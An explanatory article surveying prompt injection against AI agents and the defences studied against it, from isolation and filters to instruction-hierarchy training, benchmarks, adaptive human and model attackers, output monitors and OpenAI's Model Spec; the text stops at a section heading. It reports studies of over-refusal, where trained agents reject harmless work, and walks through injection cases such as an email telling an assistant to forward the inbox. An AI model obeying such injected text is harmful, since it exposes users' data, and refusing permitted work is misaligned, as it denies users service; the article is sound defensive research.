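# Prompt injection defences for AI agents: execution isolation, instruction-hierarchy training, and the limits of both

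## What prompt injection is and what a complete defence would have to do

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he complains that many people now use it too loosely. The attack matters most for AI agents, because an agent can send email, spend money and run code.

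The two main defences are training the model to weigh instructions by their source and isolating the agent so that it can do little harm if the model follows injected instructions.

### How an agent works

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, the harness, assembles what the model reads and carries out the actions that the model asks for. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break the loop into six steps:

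1. The agent receives its prompts from the developer and the user.
2. It may fetch documents from a database.
3. It may reason in writing about what to do next.
4. The model writes a tool call: the name of a tool and the values to pass to it.
5. The harness passes the call to the tool, which runs.
6. The result goes into the context, the running text that the model reads before each step, and the loop returns to step 2.

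Each message in the context has a role. A system message sets the general rules, a developer message configures the application, a user message holds the request, and a tool message holds a tool's output. Some schemes merge the first two roles; in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the application developer writes the system message. A message's role is supposed to determine its authority, so an agent should use a web page as information and never follow instructions in it. Developers can train models to rank the roles this way.

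However, the roles are only labels inside the text. The harness joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model processes, and marks the boundaries with special tokens. A conventional program can take commands and data through separate channels, but a language model takes both through one. Whether it acts on the labels depends on its training.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well role tags work by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify which tag surrounded a passage. They trained it on identical passages of web text wrapped in different tags, so it could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probe to a short conversation in the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, following the passages that belonged to one role. The probe gave that role a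 probability of 85% with correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with every passage relabelled as user input. Its readings therefore depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the tags. This kind of confusion also predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe registered the least confusion to 70% where it registered the most.

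### One attack, step by step

Wallace and colleagues give the standard example. A developer builds an email assistant with functions to read, send, and forward messages. The user asks it to read the latest email. The model writes a call to the read function, the harness runs it, and the body of the email comes back as tool output. The body contains an ordinary note proposing a meeting at ten, followed by an instruction to forward the entire inbox to an outside address.

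The harness adds all of this to the context and runs the model again. If the model resists the attack, it tells the user about the meeting. Otherwise, it writes a series of forward calls, which the harness executes because they are well formed and the assistant has permission to forward mail. The attack works without a stolen password or a bug in the mail software.

Security engineers describe such a case by its source and its sink. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines the source as a way to influence the system, and the sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the source is the body of the email, which anyone who knows the address can write, and the sink is the forward function. If the agent had no way to forward or send mail, the emails would stay in the inbox, but the injected text would still be in the context and could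 distort the summary.

Many sinks look less dangerous than a forward button. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks that change only the values passed to a tool, such as the account that receives a payment, and not the agent's choice of tool. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the attack gets the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline and never learns why. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hotel listing with text that gets the agent to recommend that hotel. The harm in that case lies in the agent's answer, because the agent makes no improper tool call.

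Sources have become harder to spot too. According to OpenAI, early attackers could just add direct commands to a Wikipedia article, while the most effective recent attacks resemble social engineering, the kind of manipulation fraudsters use on people. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack on ChatGPT, written as a routine business email about a restructuring. In testing, it worked half the time with one particular user request. OpenAI says that detecting such a message is as difficult as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

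### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The email attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text arrives in content the agent reads and the user is the victim. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile text, for instance to turn a shop's sales assistant into a free general-purpose chatbot. Wang and colleagues add a third route, through poisoned training data or a poisoned document database. Twenty of the 37 attack papers they collected concern the indirect form.

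A jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, is an attempt to get past the safety behaviour trained into a model, for example to get help with a phishing email. It need not conflict with any instruction in the context. An attack can be both, as when a user impersonates the system message to get a forbidden answer. Willison insists on the distinction because developers who think prompt injection means embarrassing a chatbot will see it as the model vendor's problem, when their own users risk losing their data.

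### The lethal trifecta

According to Willison, an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. A mailbox gives an email assistant all three. A connector that linked agents to the code-hosting site GitHub also provided all three, because it could read public issues that anyone could file, access private repositories, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

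Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomes Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that does this by limiting outbound network requests. The limit does not rely on a model's judgement, so persuasive text cannot bypass it. OpenAI says that injected text can still reach ChatGPT and affect the accuracy of an answer. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that the mode reduces functionality and "is not meant for everyone".

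The trifecta also covers only one kind of harm, as Willison concedes. An agent with no outbound channel can still delete the user's files.

### Where a defence can act

A defender can intervene at the content, at the model or in the environment.

Some defences act on the content before or while the model reads it. A filter, usually a small classifier, drops or flags text that looks like an injection. Other methods leave the text in place and put markers around it, or repeat the user's request after each tool result. Defences that act on the model train it to disregard commands from low-ranking sources. Defences that act on the environment restrict which tools, files, credentials and network addresses the agent can use, or check each tool call against a policy. Ma and colleagues observe that defences of this last kind don't have to recognise an injection, but they require a clear specification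 of what the agent is supposed to do.

Researchers classify these defences differently. Wang and colleagues divide them into text, model and execution levels. Ma and colleagues divide them into filters, prompt-level methods and system-level methods, and count some kinds of training as prompt-level and others as system-level, so a "system-level" result in one paper may be a training result in another. No approach is clearly best. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. The execution-level defences could enforce strict limits, but some cost up to three times as much to run, and others refused so early that complex tasks became impossible. The text-level defences were cheap to run but failed against more sophisticated attacks.

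### How researchers measure a defence

The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, but it is easy to misread. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is a good example because it went through several quite different tests.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks. Attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.5 and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which measured whether an attacker succeeded within a set number of attempts. Anthropic published its own test, which gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment.

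| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, public competition | successes among all attempts | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | attacker got through | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, ten attempts | attacker got through at least once | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 100 attempts | attacker got through at least once | 63% |
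| Anthropic, model alone | successes among all attacks | 8.0% |
| Anthropic, with improved safeguards | successes among all attacks | 1.4% |

The number of attempts explains much of the spread. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 4.7%, that is 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are far above 4.7% but lower than these figures, probably because scenarios differ and in some of them the attack never succeeds. The success rate also rose with repeated attempts on the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that in one test it went from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, or to 57.1% with safeguards switched on.

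The choice of denominator matters as much. Anthropic's 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, and the attacker was allowed a hundred attempts in each environment. Readers cannot tell from this figure how many environments the attacker eventually broke.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against browser agents running Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, and that attackers in a Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. These gains are real, but zero failures in 129 scenarios would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Even that estimate assumes the scenarios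 were a random sample of everything the agent will meet, and attackers do not choose at random. Willison (2026) draws the same lesson from a public challenge in which an email-reading assistant built on Opus 4.6 withstood 6,000 attempts to extract its secrets. He thinks the labs' training is working but would still not deploy such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

The choice of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, more than anything else can. A static evaluation uses a fixed set of attacks written without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text according to how the defence responds. PIGuard, a classifier for detecting injections, blocked every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. When Ma and colleagues used a second model to rewrite the attacks, with feedback only on whether each one succeeded, 28.0% got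 through.

A defence must also leave the agent able to work, so researchers measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes. Utility usually falls through over-refusal, when the agent ignores or rejects a harmless request because it resembles an attack. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model could stop injections by never following instructions in low-ranking text, but it would then be much less useful. Ordinary content often contains instructions that an agent should follow. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that asks the visitor to log in first.

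### AgentDojo

Much of the research uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four settings (office work, Slack, travel booking and banking) in which an agent calls tools that change the simulated mailbox or bank account. The first version had 97 user tasks, each paired with every attacker goal in the same setting, for a total of 629 security cases. A later version has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and the added cases are all in the office setting, so scores from different versions are not strictly comparable.

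Ordinary code decides whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted, by inspecting the state of the simulation after the run. The designers avoided a language model as judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge as well. They report three numbers:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks solved with no attack present;
- utility under attack, the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects;
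- targeted attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Other papers define the second number more loosely. *SecOPD* uses it to record only whether the user's task succeeded, so a run in which the agent books the user's hotel and also leaks the user's data counts as a success for both the user and the attacker.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent performs tasks poorly. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones accepted the injected task but failed to complete it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo therefore also runs the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, to check whether the agent can complete them.

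The benchmark's main weakness is that a defence can score well by fixing a plan at the start and ignoring everything that arrives later. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads, and that the simulated content rarely includes helpful instructions. Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks that all require replanning and contain at least one instruction the agent needs to follow. Of the ten defences they tested on it, almost all either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Two filters, PIGuard and one from ProtectAI, reduced utility to almost zero.

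### The standard for a universal solution

A universal solution to prompt injection would stop any attacker from succeeding on any task, while keeping the agent about as useful as it was without the defence. The last condition rules out an agent that refuses everything.

This standard is strict, and a softer one is sensible for many products. Companies tolerate some fraud, and OpenAI compares its agents to customer-service staff, whose employer expects them to be misled occasionally and so limits the refunds they can issue. But attackers can easily repeat a software attack. If the competition's lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, held for a message sent to 10,000 assistants, about fifty of them would obey it. Willison says of products that advertise a 95% detection rate that 95% is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

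Testing alone can't show that a defence stops every attacker, because the next attacker may try something the testers didn't. It can only show that a defence falls short, which takes one successful attack. To establish that a defence is complete, a defender needs an argument based on how the system works, for example that the agent has no means of sending data anywhere.

"Any task" may be harder still. Ma and colleagues sort user requests by how much they leave open. In some, the user specifies the action and all its details, while in others the user specifies the action but lets the agent find the details, such as the amount to pay on a bill. In the most open kind, the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says, and attacks succeeded far more often on these requests. A user who tells an assistant to work through the action items in an email has given that email authority. A malicious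 item then appears in the same place as the legitimate ones, under the same label, and may require the same tools.

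## Developers' experiments: training models to rank instructions by source

A model's training determines whether it acts on role labels, so developers have used many examples to train models to obey the higher-ranking of two conflicting messages, then counted how often new attacks succeed. OpenAI has published two such experiments in detail, on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024 and on GPT-5-Mini in 2026.

### The 2024 experiment

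Wallace and colleagues started from an analogy with operating systems. An operating system runs its core in kernel mode, with access to the whole machine, and gives ordinary programs fewer privileges. Language models, in effect, ran every instruction in kernel mode, including one that a stranger had put on a web page. Programmers had stopped SQL injection, a similar problem, by no longer treating what users type as privileged commands. Wallace and colleagues proposed to give language models privilege levels too.

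The analogy describes the goal of this training better than its method. A computer's processor blocks privileged operations requested by ordinary programs, however the requests are written. Training only makes a model less likely to follow instructions in low-ranking text, and the wording of that text still affects whether the model follows them.

To keep the model useful, Wallace and colleagues divided lower-ranking instructions into aligned ones, which fit the goals and rules of higher-ranking instructions, and misaligned ones, which don't. If the system message sets up a car salesman bot, a user's request that it speak Spanish is aligned. Requests that it become a gardening helper or explain the Navier-Stokes equation from physics are misaligned, even though explaining the equation would break no stated rule. The model should follow aligned instructions, ignore misaligned ones where it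 can, and refuse if ignoring them leaves it with nothing to do.

The two kinds of instruction needed different training examples. For aligned instructions, the researchers used a method they call context synthesis. A language model writes a compound request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and splits it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". These parts go into messages of different rank, and the model being trained learns to respond as it would if the whole request were in the system message.

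For misaligned instructions, the developers used the opposite method, context ignorance, which trains the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing the low-ranking instruction. To cover web browsing, they took existing examples of a model using search results and trained a second model to write injections that confused the first. They then added these injections to the search results and kept the original answer as the correct one.

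The researchers treated narrow tasks such as translation and summarising more strictly, because they assumed that no instruction in the text to be processed could be aligned. To produce the correct answers, they added a temporary system message telling the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases in which GPT-4 judged that the injection had still worked, then trained the model on the remaining answers without the temporary message. They also advised developers to put the task in the system message and the text to be processed in a separate message. Many developers pasted both into one message, so the model had no boundary between the task and the text.

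The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy that they had fine-tuned only on general capability data. Robustness improved on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved, by up to 34%, on attacks that they had deliberately left out of the training data: jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password from the system message, and injections through tools other than the browser. The model had therefore learned more than how to resist the specific attacks in its training data. Describing the ranking in the system message, without any training, worked much less well. The two fine-tuned models scored similarly on standard capability tests.

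The training caused some over-refusal. The trained model did nearly as well as the comparison model on most tests of harmless requests, but it did worse on two, which consisted of innocent questions about the system message, such as whether the bot has a browser, and permitted requests written to look like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues had built both sets to probe likely weak spots, and did not expect users to notice a difference in ordinary use.

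A drawback that matters more for agents is that the training data counted every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned. Yet by the researchers' own definition, a link telling the reader to click for the basketball score is aligned when the user has asked for the score. None of their over-refusal tests contained a legitimate instruction in a tool result, so the tests could not measure how much useful work this blanket rule would prevent. The researchers listed a finer rule as future work and said their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

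Willison (2024), in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, describes tests by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who spent a weekend in July 2024 probing gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI had released with instruction-hierarchy protection. Rehberger found that the protection made little difference to common injection techniques, and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary". The test was informal, had no published rates, and used a model that is now very old.

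### A formal rule for conflicts

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model on a public dataset of the same name, which contains conflicts between instructions. They used a different kind of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give the kind that scores well.

By this time OpenAI had added a developer role, so the order was system, developer, user, tool. Guo and colleagues define what the model should do when these roles disagree. Number the roles from 1 (system) to 4 (tool). Let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, and let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Then go down the ranking and apply one rule at each step:

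- if Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ have at least one response in common, Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ;
- if they have none in common, Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Each role may narrow the set of responses that the roles above it allow. If a role's instructions would leave no permitted response, the model ignores them.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), which announced the dataset, includes a simple example of conflicting instructions. A developer sets up a mathematics tutor that must help without giving away the answer. The user asks it to solve x² + 2x + 1 = 0 and give just the answer. Suppose a system message also requires replies in English.

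| Role | Responses that satisfy it (Cᵢ) | Overlap with Bᵢ₋₁? | Responses still allowed (Bᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | replies in English | yes | replies in English |
| Developer | help that doesn't reveal the answer | yes | English help that doesn't reveal the answer |
| User | replies that state the answer | no | unchanged |

A reply of "x = −1" is therefore wrong, although the algebra is correct and the user asked for the answer. A good reply would factor the equation into (x + 1)(x + 1) = 0 and ask which value of x makes the left side zero.

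The rule is a simplification because it treats everything a role asks for as one set. If the user had asked for the answer and also for a short reply, the model could drop both requests, whereas a sensible tutor would still keep the hint short.

The 2026 rule has a more serious gap for agents. In Wallace and colleagues' email attack, the assistant can read out the latest message and also follow the instruction hidden in it to forward the inbox. Because the two instructions are compatible, the rule alone would have the assistant do both. The 2024 scheme avoids this because it counts unrelated instructions as misaligned. Under the 2026 rule, a higher-ranking message has to forbid either forwarding the inbox or, more generally, following instructions in tool results. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a general prohibition of this kind.

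### How IH-Challenge trains a model

Guo and colleagues designed the dataset around three ways in which this training can go wrong.

A model may break the higher-ranking instruction simply because the task is difficult, and penalising it for that doesn't teach it to rank instructions. The tasks therefore had to be easy and stay easy under attack. Otherwise an attacker could make the model fail by, for example, turning a small counting exercise into one with thousands of words.

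The scores may also be wrong, because developers often have a second language model judge each response, and these judges make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the system message allows only the answers "positive", "negative" and "neutral", and the attacker asks for a capital first letter. The model correctly replied "positive" in lower case, but the judge still ruled that the attack had succeeded. Reinforcement learning amplifies such mistakes because the model can learn to exploit them. Guo and colleagues instead gave each task a grader, a short Python program that checks the response. This choice excluded jailbreaks from the dataset, because no simple program can decide whether an answer is harmful.

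Finally, the model may learn a shortcut. If it trains only on guarding passwords, it can get a perfect score by refusing whenever a password comes up. The researchers mixed different types of task so that no single shortcut would score well on all of them.

| Task type | What the trusted message contains | How the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Single-constraint | one rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN | it breaks the rule |
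| Multi-constraint | two to six such rules at once | it breaks any of them |
| Input-conditioned | an order to extract something from the next message and report it in a strict format | it reports the wrong thing or uses the wrong format |
| Anti-over-refusal | one rule, followed by a harmless request reworded to look forbidden | it refuses the request |

The last type reverses the attacker's goal, which is now to make the model refuse a harmless request. In one task, the system message contains a secret PIN, and the attacker starts with a request for a dummy four-digit PIN to use in testing. The attacker has to reword this request so that a cautious model wrongly refuses it. The reworded request must also be one that a model with no caution at all would answer correctly, which keeps it harmless.

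To build the tasks, the researchers had a language model write the trusted message, the grader, and sample responses that should pass or fail. They kept a task only if its grader sorted the samples correctly, then reviewed the tasks by hand. Each task has an empty slot for the low-ranking message. The grader checks only whether the response obeys the trusted message, so it remains valid no matter what the attacker writes there.

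An attacker model without safety guardrails fills the slot during training, in a loop:

1. It proposes a message.
2. A tool inserts the message into the task, runs the current version of the model in training, and applies the grader. The attacker learns whether the model passed, with some diagnostics and sometimes the model's response.
3. The attacker revises the message and tries again, until it stops of its own accord or uses up its budget of tool calls.

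The attacker's final message completes the training example. The model in training produces several responses to it, and the grader scores them. A policy-gradient update then adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring responses more probable. The researchers also mixed in ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, so that the model would not lose other skills. The attacker's weights stay fixed, but its attacks become harder because it tests them against the model as it improves.

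### What the training changed

Guo and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5-Mini and named the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness is the share of prompts on which the model follows the higher-ranking instruction when a lower-ranking one conflicts with it. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
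|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's internal injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Harmless requests, TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Science questions, GPQA Diamond | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
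| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The top three rows are good evidence that the training generalises. They come from conversations in which human testers had attacked earlier OpenAI models over several turns, and many such conflicts are too subtle for a Python grader. Training on artificial tasks about PINs and banned words still improved results on these conversations. It did not improve results on conflicts between system and developer messages, and Guo and colleagues do not explain why.

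The training also made the model more responsive to safety policies. With a safety policy in the system message, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model remained about as helpful as before. This is probably because a forbidden request conflicts with the system message, so the model can treat it like any other conflict between instructions.

On OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, the failure rate fell from 56% to zero. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it fell from 12% to 9%, so about three quarters of the failures remained. OpenAI describes the internal test as attacks like one it had demonstrated on an older version of Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The internal result shows that the new model no longer fails on a known family of attacks. CyberSecEval 2 is a better guide to how far the improvement extends beyond that family, although it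 also includes other conflicts between instructions.

Both results depend on some transfer from one role to another. In all four sample tasks in the paper's appendix, the attack arrives in a user message, while an indirect injection arrives in a tool result.

The last two rows show that the trained model did worse in chat and on style. On questions representative of real ChatGPT conversations, it won five percentage points less often. Its preference score, a measure of style, fell by six points. OpenAI's announcement puts these results alongside those for science and mathematics questions under the heading "No capability regressions", which is true only of the science and mathematics results. Guo and colleagues call the regressions slight, but they might matter more to a company that competes on how pleasant its assistant is to use.

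The researchers also retrained the model with some task types left out, to see what each contributed. Higher scores are again better, so a high over-refusal score means the model seldom refused harmless requests.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four types | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without anti-over-refusal | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
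| Multi-constraint and input-conditioned only | 92.4% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 75.1% |

Without the anti-over-refusal tasks, the model was slightly more robust and slightly safer, so a developer who looked only at robustness would have picked this version. It was also much less useful, scoring 12 points lower on harmless requests and 16 points lower on helpfulness.

### Attackers who adapt

The injection results described so far all come from static tests. Guo and colleagues also ran two adaptive tests, one with human attackers and one with a trained model as the attacker.

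For the human test, the developers recruited 127 remote workers across the United States, with education ranging from high school to a doctorate. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a system and a task type. The systems were the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with an output monitor. The monitor was a second copy of the model that read the conversation and judged whether the response respected the ranking. If it detected a violation, the attack counted as a failure.

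The payment scheme encouraged serious effort. On top of base pay, each combination carried a bounty of $30 for every worker assigned to it, usually $510 in total, and those who broke it split the money. The fewer workers who succeeded, the more each earned, so they had no reason to share working methods.

| System | Attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Successes per attempt |
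|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The training cut the success rate by about two thirds even though the workers tried harder against the trained model. The monitor's benefit is less certain. The workers succeeded on about 19 tasks with the monitor and 31 without it, out of roughly 270 for each system, and chance could account for some of that difference.

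There were only 19 task types, so a "task" in the table must be one worker's attack on one type. About 14 workers attacked each type on the trained model. If each had an independent 11.7% chance of success, at least one of the 14 would succeed about 82% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster on the easier types, but for a defender who has to stop every attacker, the chance that at least one succeeds matters more than the 11.7% rate.

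For the automated test, the researchers trained a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails to attack GPT-5-Mini-R, which they left unchanged. They rewarded the attacker whenever the grader found that GPT-5-Mini-R had broken its trusted instruction. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but succeeded more and more often as its training went on. It improved much more slowly when the output monitor was in place.

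A fixed defender is a realistic assumption, because companies update their products only occasionally and attackers can keep practising between updates. The attacker here had some advantages, including a capable model to start from and exact feedback on every attempt. Many real attackers also get feedback, though more slowly, by seeing whether the stolen email arrives.

The monitor was useful here, although the same researchers had found little use for it on fixed tests. In those tests they tried repeating the trusted instruction after the untrusted text, explaining the ranking in the system message, having a second model check or rewrite the response, and choosing the best of four responses. Some of these additions helped the original GPT-5-Mini while slightly reducing its capability. They helped the trained model little, reduced its capability more, and in some cases made it less robust.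 A developer relying on the fixed tests alone might have removed the monitor, which would have made an adaptive attacker's work easier.

### Why a perfect score and successful attacks can both be right

GPT-5-Mini-R scored 1.00 on the internal injection test, yet workers got it to break its rules on 11.7% of tasks. These results are consistent because a perfect score on a static test shows only that the model handles the messages on that test correctly, while an adaptive attacker can search for any message it mishandles. Training can fix the model's response to every message on the test and still leave a great many others that it mishandles.

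The number of attempts matters too. Only 0.4% of the workers' attempts against the trained model succeeded, so a static test of 100 attempts drawn at random from theirs would have about a 67% chance (0.996^100) of finding no failures. The model would then get a perfect score even though a persistent attacker would eventually succeed.

The internal test covered harmful agent behaviour, such as sending malicious emails, while the workers attacked the IH-Challenge tasks, for example by trying to extract a PIN from a chatbot. The 11.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often an indirect injection would succeed against an agent running this model, and Guo and colleagues did not run an adaptive test to measure that.

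They end by asking what would happen if attacker and defender trained at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) has since presented an attacker model trained by self-play. One reason it gives is that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

### How OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions

The ranking in these experiments comes from OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from 2024, put the platform (OpenAI's own rules) above the developer, the developer above the user, and the user above tools, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By default, it classed quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as untrusted data, and models had to treat any instructions in them "as information rather than instructions to follow". The February 2025 version put untrusted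 text last of five levels, below OpenAI's optional guidelines, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

This default closes the gap in the formal rule. If the highest-ranking role forbids the model from following instructions in tool output, then forwarding the inbox because of an instruction in an email falls outside B₁, the set of responses that role allows. This is true even though the assistant could forward the inbox and also do what the user asked.

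OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, announcing the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version groups the rules under five values and places the ranking of instructions under the first, faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

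In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", which implies that tool output still has no authority of its own. Root-level instructions rank highest and can come only from the Spec, but the Spec also contains lower-ranked principles. Users can explicitly override its user-level principles, and its guidelines are weaker still, since a model may set them aside when the context merely implies that it should. In October, a principle relevant to agents, that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, moved down from root level to user level. More encouragingly for defenders, the Spec's list of the main sources of risk now includes manipulation by third parties, separately from harmful instructions by users and developers.

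One reason for OpenAI to rank instructions by who gives them is to avoid ruling on many moral questions. In *our approach to the model spec*, the company explains that it would be ruling on such questions very broadly if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society. But to rank instructions by source, a model has to know where each one came from, and Ye and colleagues found that models judge this largely by writing style.

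The ranking also gives little guidance once a user has given a document authority. The 2024 text allowed this by letting an explicit instruction outside the quoted material override the default. For example, when a user asks an agent to pay the invoices in a mailbox, a fraudulent account number in one of them does not conflict with anything the user said.

The October version relies more on judgement in such cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German trade press, describes a new section on how models should use memories, files and tool results. Preferences that a model infers from such context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. In the Spec's example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks the user before paying one with changed bank details. A model that did this reliably would stop a common kind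 of payment fraud without having to identify the invoice as an attack. OpenAI concedes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

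## Follow-up experiments: other training methods and what they cost

OpenAI kept the ordinary message format and changed its training examples. Other researchers have changed the format, the training objective, or how the model represents each token. Most of them worked on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, so outsiders were able to test the same methods on agents. Some of the trained agents could barely work.

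### Reserved markers and preference pairs

*StruQ* (2024) introduced structured queries. Ordinary front-end software receives the developer's prompt and the untrusted data separately, then joins them with reserved tokens that mark where each part begins. *StruQ* fine-tuned models on text in this format to follow the prompt and treat the rest as data. A well-written front end keeps real markers out of the data, but an attacker can still write something that looks like one.

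These models resisted handwritten injections well but did worse against injections optimised by a program. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attributed this to the training objective, because StruQ only made the right response more likely. In a classifier with two labels, that automatically makes the wrong label less likely. But a language model has so many possible responses that the right one can become more likely while the attacker's preferred response stays almost as likely as before.

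SecAlign therefore shows the model a good and a bad response to the same attacked input. One of the paper's examples has four parts:

- the trusted instruction asks for a Python function that performs a given task;
- the data describes the task, checking whether a number is prime, and ends with an injected question about whether dinosaurs exist;
- the preferred answer is the Python function;
- the rejected answer is "No, dinosaurs are extinct."

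The injected question and its answer come from another entry in the same public dataset, so a script can build thousands of these examples by joining strings, and nobody has to judge the answers.

The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for teaching models human preferences. Let x be the attacked input, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before training. The model minimises

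L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant, usually 0.1. At the start the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the Python function twice as likely and the dinosaur answer a thousand times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.38. Most of that fall comes from the rejected answer, which StruQ's objective did not include. The comparison with the frozen copy helps keep the model close to its original behaviour.

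In the 2024 tests, the strongest optimised attacks succeeded 1% of the time on one SecAlign model and 8% on another, compared with 27% and 45% for StruQ. The quality of ordinary chat answers did not fall. But each test was a single question and answer, and none required the model to call a tool.

### A role signal on every token

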